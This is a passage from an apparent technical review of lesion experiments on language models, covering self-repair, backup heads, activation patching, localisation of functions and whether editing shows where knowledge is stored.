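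In the third mechanism, a later layer stops cancelling part of the head's output, which requires no extra activity. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later feed-forward block cancels 0.7x of it. Zeroing the head leaves the block with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this in the last feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. On a typical token, the neuron that repaired most had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the lesion. The neurons involved varied from token to token, and none was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

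### The studies of 2023 and 2024

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, much larger than the small models covered here. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured each later block's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top choice. In their examples, disabling attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more, and late feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. For attention lesions in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. Compensation tracked the lesioned layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance.

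The model had trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't depend on training with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it happens instead because many layers reduce whatever error remains in the hidden state. A later head would then perform a function that an earlier one had not performed. As evidence, they report that GPT-2's backup heads start moving names when given the hidden state that the primary heads normally receive. They also note that some kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

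Their own measurements used single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model compensated for more than it had lost, and for some heads with a large direct effect, the direct effect barely predicted the total effect. An average of 70 per cent in one model on factual prompts therefore doesn't predict how much another model will compensate on a given token.

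### Small models compensate more on the name task

The best recent evidence on model size comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They silenced attention heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Silencing ten heads directly reduces the right name's margin by different amounts in different models, so they compared the models at an equal direct loss. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model compensated by about 0.55, leaving its margin slightly above normal, while the 12-billion-parameter model had a net loss of about 0.38.

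Most of the compensation in the smallest model came from heads that normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to repeat. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, these heads reduce the margin by 1.1 logits, a quarter of its size, so the margin can recover substantially if they reduce it less after the retrieval heads are lesioned. In the largest model, they reduce it by only 0.2 logits.

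In a second test, the team used 2,000 new prompts and held selected later heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The direct loss was about 0.8. Negative values mean that the margin rose.

| Pythia model | Direct loss | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
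| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, holding both groups of heads at their old outputs brings the loss at the output close to the direct loss, so these heads account for nearly all the repair. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same intervention produces twice the direct loss. Holding heads at their old outputs in an altered network evidently does some damage itself, so the extra loss doesn't measure only the repair that the intervention prevents.

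A larger model may lose less from a given lesion to begin with, and then recover less of what it does lose. That would reconcile these results with the greater tolerance of larger models for single-layer lesions that produce clear symptoms at 1 billion parameters. Matching the direct loss removes any advantage a model gets from spreading its work over more heads, and Gupta and colleagues counted 98 retrieval heads in the smallest model and 389 in the largest. The evidence covers only one task with fixed sentence templates, although the trend with size also appeared when the team coarsely rounded the heads' weights instead of silencing the heads.

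### A response to damage, or an opposition that was always there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components counteract an earlier one all the time, rather than switching on when it is lesioned. In their view, removing the earlier component just leaves them nothing to counteract. An ordinary lesion can't distinguish these two explanations, because it gives only two measurements, one with the component intact and one with it removed, and both a switch and a straight line fit two points.

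They therefore varied the signal in steps. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons carried over half of the verdict. The team set these neurons to values on a scale λ, where 1 is the intact value, 0 carries no information about truth, and −1 is the value for the matching statement of the opposite kind. They found that a later unit's support for the verdict roughly follows

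E = own + γλ

With own = 1 and γ = −3, a unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. The unit's sensitivity γ is the same in all three cases, although the change in its contribution can look like a backup switching on.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the values at ½ and −½ well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect showed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution grows as more of the three primary heads are silenced, which also fits a fixed sensitivity better than a switch. The proportions among the 81 units may not hold for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose those 81 for weights that tie them to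 words for truth and falsity.

Their scale also shows why the amount of compensation depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 0 on the true statement pushes λ to −2, a stronger sign of falsity than the false statement itself gives. Removing the signal would require setting the neuron to the midpoint, 2. Zeroing also causes problems through normalisation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting that token. By contrast, rescaling by normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, probably because swapping in a realistic value barely changes the length of the hidden state.

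### What compensation does to a similarity curve

The distance between intact and lesioned states, plotted layer by layer, may jump at the lesion and then decline. Three different processes can produce this decline, so it isn't enough to show that later layers have repaired the damage. In a simple example, the intact state just after the damaged layer is (2, 4, 0) and the lesioned state is (0, 4, 0), a relative distance of 0.45. The output score is the sum of the first and third coordinates, ignoring the final normalisation.

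| What later layers do | Intact final state | Lesioned final state | Length of difference | Relative distance | Score, intact and lesioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore most of the lost value | (2, 4, 0) | (1.55, 4, 0) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2 and 1.55 |
| Add a large update to both | (2, 20, 0) | (0, 20, 0) | 2 | 0.10 | 2 and 0 |
| Add a large update and supply the lost value elsewhere | (2, 28, 0) | (0, 28, 2) | 2.83 | 0.10 | 2 and 2 |

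The relative distance falls from 0.45 to 0.10 in every case. In the second case, it falls because a large shared update dilutes the difference, not because anything has recovered. The norm of hidden states usually grows with depth, so some dilution is likely after almost any lesion.

Researchers can distinguish recovery from dilution by measuring the absolute length of the difference. If the later layers added the same updates as in the intact model, the difference would stay at δₖ₊₁, the change made by the damaged layer k, and the relative distance on entering layer l would be ‖δₖ₊₁‖ / ‖hₗ‖. The states already recorded are enough to plot this dilution curve. Where the measured relative distance is below the curve, later layers have shrunk the difference.

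Even if the difference between the lesioned and intact models really does shrink in later layers, the lesioned model may not have recovered anything useful. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern also emerged during the training of OLMo 2 1B, but it is absent from GPT-2. Suppose a layer adds a vector a and the next layer normally removes 0.3a. If a lesion silences the first layer and the next one now adds 0.1a, the difference shrinks from a to 0.6a. Three quarters of that shrinkage is the 0.3a that the intact model removes anyway. The added 0.1a reflects a finding in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing a layer's contribution could make the next layer push in the same direction as that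 contribution instead of the opposite one.

If later layers repair the damage by a different route, the model's output recovers but the internal difference from the intact model doesn't shrink. To confirm this, the researcher holds the later components at the outputs they produce in the intact model and checks whether the model's output gets worse, with randomly chosen components as a control. Under pure dilution this changes nothing, because those components were already producing their intact outputs. The peak distances and average CKA scores that Roll and colleagues published can't distinguish these cases for lesions in small models.

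A difference that shrinks with depth is also a poor predictor of whether the model still works. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) corrupted the input text instead of the weights, then compared the average hidden states of the clean and corrupted texts. In Phi-3.5, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the initial difference shrank by between a third and three fifths by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, it mostly grew with depth. Yet in a test with three other kinds of typing error, Llama kept 87 to 90 per cent of its correct answers, while Phi kept only 60 to 72 per cent.

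The one relevant result from very small models is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested how well hidden states distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in models of 14 and 410 million parameters. It reports that silencing heads in earlier layers chosen for this function had the same effect by the final layers as silencing baseline heads. Later layers may have repaired the damage, or other heads may have been performing the same function all along.

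### Survival without repair

That second possibility, redundancy, requires no response to the lesion. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) covers induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage by finding what came next the first time. Replacing the five strongest with their mean output removed between 3.6 per cent (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7 per cent of this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, 443 of the 1,024 heads together accounted for 97.1 per cent of it. An ability spread over hundreds of heads can survive the loss of five even if no other head changes its behaviour. Detecting compensation would require comparing the other heads' contributions before and after the lesion.

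Some functions may have no compact substitute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched the remaining connections in the same way and recovered almost none of the function. This search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

### Repair by retraining

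Retraining changes the weights, so a model that recovers through retraining may not have had any spare capacity when it was lesioned. Lesioning even a single weight can severely damage a model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed individual weights that earlier work had identified as critical in five models. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.7 to 27.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But not every large weight is critical, since zeroing the largest weights in five other models, including Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no measurable effect.

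An independent researcher deleted one such weight from the down matrix of OLMo-1B's second layer, which raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. To try to repair the model, the researcher froze all the weights and trained one added vector, in the same row as the deleted weight, to make the model's predictions match the intact model's. After 400 training steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2. This reversed about 93 per cent of the increase in log perplexity, but perplexity was still 45 per cent above normal.

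The trained vector did not simply restore the missing weight. Its cosine with the original row was only 0.13, and keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model noticeably worse. The researcher describes it as a new, distributed circuit, which is true of its inputs, but each row of a down matrix produces a single coordinate of the block's output. The lesion and the patch therefore act on the same coordinate of the hidden state, and every later layer is unchanged. The repaired model probably uses different neurons to reach a similar hidden state. Comparing the hidden states of the intact and repaired models would test this, and training a patch in another row would show whether the repair has to pass through that coordinate.

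Critical weights are also poor targets for further training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of an undamaged OLMo-1B, its accuracy fell to 26.3 per cent. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the down matrices raised it to 64.2 per cent.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied where a lost function reappears. They used small models trained to label names in text and ranked the neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words. In the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT, they zeroed the top-ranked half of the neurons. The labelling F1 score (1 is perfect) dropped from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept of a place name reappeared in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that had already responded to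 related words. Those neurons kept some of their old meaning.

The control weakens the claim that the team removed the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, zeroing the same number of random neurons did more harm than zeroing the chosen ones, cutting F1 from 0.443 to 0.219. Recovery was also slower, but F1 reached 0.453 after eight passes, slightly above its original value, so a network that has lost half its neurons at random can evidently relearn the task too.

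A lesioned model can regain its score with further training without regaining its old hidden states. If it starts recognizing place names in earlier layers, it could label them almost as well as before and still differ greatly from the intact model in a layer-by-layer comparison. Some of those differences would come from the extra training itself, so the comparison also needs to include an undamaged copy trained on the same data for just as long.

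## Can hidden states show where the damage or the damaged function is?

If an intact copy of the model is available for comparison, it is easy to tell from the hidden states which layer a lesion damaged. The hidden states are much weaker evidence of where the model normally carries out the lost function. The two models' states may differ most at yet another layer.

Suppose a lesion in layer 2 garbles how the model represents nouns. An undamaged head in layer 9 normally copies "plural" from "keys" to "cabinet", but it now has nothing useful to copy, so the model writes "is" instead of "are". The hidden states might differ most from the intact model's after layer 12, where a feed-forward block responds strongly to the unfamiliar input. The largest change would then be in neither the damaged layer nor the layer where the copying needed for agreement happens.

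### Finding the damaged layer

A lesion can't change anything before it, so the first layer whose output differs between the intact and lesioned models on identical text contains the damage. Recording hidden states between the attention and feed-forward blocks narrows the location to one block. Both models have to run on the same software at the same numerical precision, or rounding errors will produce small differences from the first layer onwards.

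The first difference reveals only the earliest lesion. To find others, a researcher can give each intact layer the state that the lesioned model's layer received, and compare the results:

eₗ = h̃ₗ₊₁ − h̃ₗ − fₗ(h̃ₗ)

Here h̃ₗ is the lesioned model's state entering layer l, and fₗ is the function the intact layer computes. If layer l is undamaged, eₗ is zero no matter how distorted the layer's input is.

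The earlier toy network shows why this works better than looking for the largest difference. Its lesion was in layer 1, but the states differed more after layer 2 (by 2.24) than after layer 1 (by 2). The lesioned model's state was (1, 2) entering both layers. The intact layer 1 would add (2, 0) to that state, but the lesioned one added nothing, so e₁ = (−2, 0). Layer 2 would add nothing to that state in the intact model and added nothing in the lesioned model, so e₂ = (0, 0).

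The test can't detect damage to weights that the chosen text never uses. It also can't distinguish full lesions of the gate, up and down matrices from one another, because they are equivalent. Anyone with both sets of weights can find the damage by comparing them directly, but eₗ also measures how much the damage changes a layer's output on real text.

### Do layers that change the state more matter more?

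Borobia and colleagues tested two possible ways to predict from an intact model which layers are most important to its performance. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. In each Falcon block, ordinary attention runs in parallel with a state-space path, which carries a running summary of the text. They removed one component from one layer at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (science).

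The first predictor was norm change, ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖, measured on 512 tokens of Wikipedia text. It compares the hidden states before and after a layer in the same model, not the states of an intact and a lesioned model.

The second used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one. The researcher applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix U to the state after any layer:

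pₗ = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

If pₗ gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after layer 10, the output matrix can already decode a preference for "are" from that state. Borobia and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the lens probabilities with and without each component.

| Model | Correlation of norm change with accuracy loss | Correlation of logit-lens divergence with accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
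| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.547 (p = 0.006) | −0.070 (p = 0.744) |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 0.265 (p = 0.025) | −0.005 (p = 0.970) |

Norm change therefore accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss in Qwen and 7 per cent in Falcon. Skipping a layer in Qwen removes its whole update, hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, so the norm change is the length of the change that the lesion directly makes, relative to the incoming state. In Falcon, each lesion removed only one of a block's two paths, but the norm change covers the whole block, which may be why the correlation is weaker. The two lesions in each of Falcon's 36 blocks also share one norm change, so the p-value for the 72 lesions is probably too small.

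The first layer may account for much of the Qwen result. Its norm change was 1.98, compared with averages of 0.50 for the other linear-attention layers and 0.59 for the ordinary attention layers, and removing the layer caused the second-largest loss of accuracy. Recomputing the correlation without this layer, or using ranks, would show how much the result depends on it.

The logit lens failed as a predictor because it was most sensitive to damage that had little effect on these tests. In Falcon, the largest divergences came from the state-space path in late layers, with 32.0 at layer 30 and 11.1 at layer 33. Yet removing that path from the last third of the network lowered the MMLU score only from 0.568 to 0.538, while removing it from the first third lowered it to 0.255. Late hidden states are already close to the form that the output matrix converts to vocabulary scores, so damage there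 shows up strongly in the lens. Early damage may be hard to see through the lens at first but still disrupt what all later layers compute.

### Finding a lesion without an intact copy

A lesioned model's errors are a better guide to the lesion's strength than to its location. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues tested this in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026), using the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, which is much larger than a small language model. They added noise to one of its 40 layers at a time, varying the share of affected units from 0 to 100 per cent and the noise level over 11 values, for a total of 4,840 combinations. Each lesioned model named 175 drawings. They then trained a small neural network to predict the lesion's settings from 166 features of the answers.

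| Setting to recover | Result on held-out lesions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units affected | 57% of variance explained | – |
| Noise level | 32% of variance explained | – |
| Exact layer | 14.8% correct | 2.5% |
| Layer, to within 5 | 77.6% correct | 27.5% |

The team then applied the recovered settings to a fresh copy of the model. In 81.4 per cent of cases, the new lesion closely reproduced the original mix of naming errors. Whether the network had identified the exact layer did not significantly affect this rate. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate was 79.9 per cent with the recovered settings, 62.8 per cent with a random layer and 42.4 per cent with the recovered layer but average strength.

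Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with redundancy across layers, though they acknowledge that their method may contribute to it. The same result could also occur if naming a picture requires something from each of layers 5 to 15 that no other layer can supply, since damage to any of them could then cause similar errors. The exact-layer score also has a ceiling, because one in eleven combinations damages none of the units, leaving no lesion to locate.

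Hidden states would help most where a lesion removes a component completely, because a researcher does not need an intact copy of the model to see that a layer or attention block adds nothing. Partial damage is harder to recognise without knowing what is normal. For example, the undamaged first layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B changes the state about four times as much as a typical linear-attention layer, so it could easily be mistaken for a damaged one. A related model might show the usual size of each layer's update, but differences between the two models would limit how small a lesion it could reveal.

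If the weights are available, they may be more informative than the hidden states. For example, the noise used on LLaVA increases the typical size of the weights by a factor of √(1 + σ²), where σ is the noise level. The factor is 1.5 for σ = 1.1 and 2.2 for σ = 2.0, so a layer with noise on all its units would stand out from its neighbours.

Changes made by training can be much harder to see. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) wrote facts about invented people into known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They put 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. During training, texts about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. A classifier used to detect traces of this procedure in the finished weights reached an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438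 for guessing.

### Searching for heads that produce a chosen deficit

If language functions had separate locations, damage to different components should produce different kinds of breakdown. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tests this with CLAMP, the classifier-guided head search described earlier, targeting aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, which covered seven models and two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich). With four Qwen3.5 models added, it succeeded in 54 of 66 settings, and the failures produced gibberish.

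The lesions ranged from a single head to 578 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-1B, the smallest of the Pythia models, they covered 8 to 35 of the 128 heads.

For the same model and task, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across 13 such pairs, they had 517 heads in common, compared with 165 expected by chance. This overlap arises early in the search, because when silencing a single head made the text more Broca-like, it usually made the text more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93).

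The type of aphasia also did not carry over to other prompts. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the target type in only 1 of 184 scored answers to prompts that the search hadn't used. General damage did carry over, as the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions was 8.5 for the intact models and 4 for the lesioned ones.

This undermines the claim that the search isolated circuits for distinct language functions. Greedy decoding gives one answer per lesion, so the search could try up to 15,000 answers to find one that the classifier scored above 0.5. The 38 successes show that lesioning some combination of heads can produce a chosen kind of text on one prompt, but a circuit for a function such as grammar should also matter on other prompts.

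### What patching adds to a similarity curve

A similarity curve shows how much the states differ at each layer, but some large differences have no effect on the output. Activation patching can show which differences matter, by the share of the lost performance that each restored state brings back:

share recovered = (patched − lesioned) / (intact − lesioned)

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet", the intact model prefers "are" to "is" by 3 logits, and the lesioned model prefers "is" by 1, a margin of −1. A researcher restores the states after layer 8, one token at a time.

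| Token restored | Distance between intact and lesioned state | Margin after restoring | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 40 | −1.0 | 0% |
| "keys" | 3 | 2.0 | 75% |
| "cabinet" | 9 | −0.6 | 10% |

The distances are largest at the first token, but the damage to agreement passes mainly through "keys". Copying the lesioned state of "keys" into the intact model would show whether that change alone is enough to cause the error. But the patch identifies only a route that the information takes after layer 8, and an earlier layer may have computed that information.

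*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses patching to test when the silenced heads matter. The researchers restored the normal outputs of all of a lesion's heads while the model read the prompt, then left the heads silenced while it wrote its answer. This undid 53 of the 54 lesions. Restoring every silenced head makes all the states on the prompt the same as in the intact model, so the patch is equivalent to starting the lesion after the prompt. The result is therefore about timing, showing that nearly all these lesions have to act while the model is reading.

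A lesion counted as undone if the model's answer no longer met the target, even if it was gibberish. In 40 of the 53 cases, the intact model's answer had counted as normal speech. After the patch, 22 of these 40 answers counted as normal speech again and 13 as gibberish. Restoring a single head undid the lesion for 3,579 of the 4,600 heads tested, but 80 per cent of the answers long enough to score were gibberish. Almost any disturbance had a similar effect, since deleting one random direction from the residual stream undid 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions.

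The short questions give better evidence of repair because they have right answers. Restoring all the heads on the prompt raised the median score from 4 to 8 out of 15, close to the intact models' 8.5. Restoring only the best single head for each lesion, out of at most eight tried, gave a median of 5.5. The models evidently depend on these heads' output while processing the prompt, though this doesn't show what each head does.

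### From "damage here impairs X" to "X is located here"

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes an ideal case of localisation in which each subtask is necessary for the whole task, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. The first two conditions imply that removing the group must harm performance on the whole task. Lesion studies usually reason in the opposite direction, from harm to location, which requires several further premises.

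One premise of using lesions to locate a function is that the harm comes from losing what the component computed. Zeroing can also cause harm by giving later layers unfamiliar input, and a large enough lesion impairs everything. Comparing the lesion with random ones of the same size helps with the problem of lesion size. In image classifiers, Hod and colleagues compared each group of closely connected neurons with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The connected groups were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but they weren't always more important on average.

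Cui and colleagues spread their lesions over every layer. This rules out damage to one critical layer as the explanation for their results, but it also means the lesions can't show which layer matters.

The inference also assumes that the component performs X itself, rather than supplying something that X needs. The lesion in layer 2 that garbles nouns would fail this condition, because it stops agreement even though the damaged component doesn't perform the copying step. Borobia and colleagues found that lesions in early and middle layers did the most harm, as one would expect if later layers depend on them, whatever functions the early layers have. Restoring the later head's normal input would help separate the two explanations. If agreement then returns, the head still works and the lesion had only disrupted its input.

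A third assumption is that the component serves X in particular. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, silencing as few as five heads could lower performance on the target task by up to 60 per cent while largely sparing unrelated tasks. But the study also found "universal heads", whose loss damaged many abilities. Someone who silenced a universal head and tested only mathematics could mistake it for a mathematics head.

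*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) gives a simple example of a shared component in a network that repeats words. Silencing unit 49 raised errors to as much as 80 per cent for both real and invented words. The network stopped before finishing the word. A test using only real words might have led a researcher to call unit 49 a vocabulary unit.

Saying that a function is located in one part of a model implies that little of it happens elsewhere. In the compressed-sensing study, performance was poor when the researchers kept the heads they had identified and silenced most of the others, so those heads were necessary but not sufficient. Wang and colleagues found that lesions aimed at Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were hard to tell apart by test score in the ordinary OLMo model, which they take as a sign that it distributes language functions widely. In OLMoE, which has separate experts,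 the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than the Broca lesions. However, a difference in overall score doesn't establish that the lesions affect different functions, because one lesion may be more severe.

Distribution and self-repair can also hide a component's role. Suppose two heads can each do the same job, and performance falls by c only when both are missing. Silencing heads one at a time would make both seem unimportant. The compressed-sensing method silences random sets of heads and fits a regression that adds up their separate effects. If it silences each head with probability q, the regression will estimate a loss of about qc for each head, which understates their joint importance but still detects it.

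### The reply from double dissociation

Neuropsychologists partly answer these objections with double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs X but spares Y, and another impairs Y but spares X. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) cites the contrast between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia as the classic evidence that grammar and meaning can break down separately.

A single dissociation, in which a lesion impairs task X but spares task Y, is weaker evidence than a double dissociation because X may just be harder than Y. Suppose both tasks use the same resource, of which an intact model has 100 units. Mathematics needs 90 units and verb agreement needs 40. A lesion that leaves 60 units abolishes mathematics and spares agreement, although the tasks share every component. No lesion to this resource could abolish agreement and spare mathematics, so finding a lesion that does would rule out this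 explanation.

When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from the middle third of Falcon's layers, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 0.40 to 0, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell only from 0.736 to 0.555. They suggest that attention in the middle layers is specifically critical for mathematical reasoning. But mathematics may be the most fragile task because it is difficult. Removing attention from the first third also left mathematics accuracy at 0.04, which is 2 correct answers out of 50, and it fell to zero or nearly zero after most of their large lesions.

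Their results do contain a faint crossed pattern. Removing early attention lowered the score by 49 points on ARC-Challenge and 7 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings. Removing middle attention lowered the scores by 18 and 10 points. Early attention therefore mattered more for ARC-Challenge and middle attention slightly more for HellaSwag. But both lesions impaired performance on both tests, and the reversal depends on a 3-point difference on HellaSwag.

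When the researchers silenced the word-repetition network's units one at a time, they found only a single dissociation between real and invented words. The compressed-sensing study comes closer to a double dissociation because it found different heads for different abilities. However, its mathematics problems require a written solution, while the general benchmarks used to check for side effects are multiple-choice, so heads that help a model sustain a long answer could look like mathematics heads. The evidence would be stronger if silencing the code-writing heads spared mathematics and silencing the mathematics heads spared code writing, since both tasks require long answers.

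Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that each function has its own component. In Plaut and Shallice's reading network, damage to one route and severe damage to the other had opposite effects on abstract and concrete words, yet both routes processed both kinds of word. The lesions disrupted different stages of shared processing, and abstract and concrete words depended on those stages to different degrees.

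In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) adapt this logic to a component that a model never had. They argue that earlier models of naming were circular evidence that choosing a word and assembling its sounds are separate stages, because researchers had built both stages into the models. LLaVA has no stage for assembling sounds, so the team predicted that its errors under noise would fall on the same pictures as patients' errors of meaning, but not their errors of sound.

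In data from 88 patients, rank correlations were 0.32 to 0.50 for six of eight response types. The correlations for similar-sounding words and for invented words unrelated to the target were 0.11 and 0.08, neither significant. This fits the prediction, but a model without a sound stage can't show the opposite dissociation. The six also included invented words that sounded like the target, although the classic account assigns these to the sound stage. The pattern was strongest for noise in layer 22 of 40. Damage there best reproduces the patients' difficulties, but that doesn't mean the model chooses words there.

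### Editing as a test of location

Researchers have also tried to confirm where a function is by editing the component thought to carry it out. They reason that the component is responsible for a behaviour if changing it alters that behaviour as intended. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) challenged this reasoning with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

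They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in their example reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the clean activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They compared the results with how well ROME, a method that makes a small change to one down matrix, could replace the fact with a false one.

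At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. This is partly because ROME's average scores were above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The results for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, are stronger evidence that tracing adds little. For these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

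Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information passes through the model, while editing shows where an intervention works. They also conclude that an edit can override what other layers contribute. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the model's answer for Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. After the edit, "Germany" was the top word under the logit lens by layer 24. Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa among the ten most probable tokens appeared at layer 39. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit added a new route to an answer instead of rewriting the old one.

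Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even clearer failure in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to select the 16 of its 1,024 heads that best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well, which would normally count as good evidence of location. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, however, the random heads often did just as well as the selected ones. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of these could each make the model about as truthful as training it on the same objective without restricting the change to particular heads.

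A lesion can change a model in fewer ways than an optimised edit can, because silencing a head can't give it a new function. Searching thousands of lesions for one that produces a chosen output restores some of that flexibility, so the head-lesion study needs a similar control. Repeating its search with the best heads excluded would show whether silencing other sets of heads can produce the same aphasic text.

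Knowing where facts are stored seems to help with erasing them. Boglioni and colleagues could check this because they had chosen which weights stored each group's facts. Existing methods for making a model forget appeared to work, judging by its output, but they targeted the right weights imprecisely and the facts could resurface. A simple method restricted to the right weights erased the facts more robustly. So although causal tracing failed to guide edits, location may still matter for changing a model. However, the training procedure in this study forced the facts into specific weights, and facts learned in ordinary training may not have such a well-defined location.

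Researchers could also use these models to test whether lesion methods find a known location. Resetting a group's 5 per cent of the weights to their values before the facts were added would be a cleaner test than zeroing them, which would also remove whatever those weights did before. Resetting would still undo what the weights had learned from the ordinary text in the same training run.
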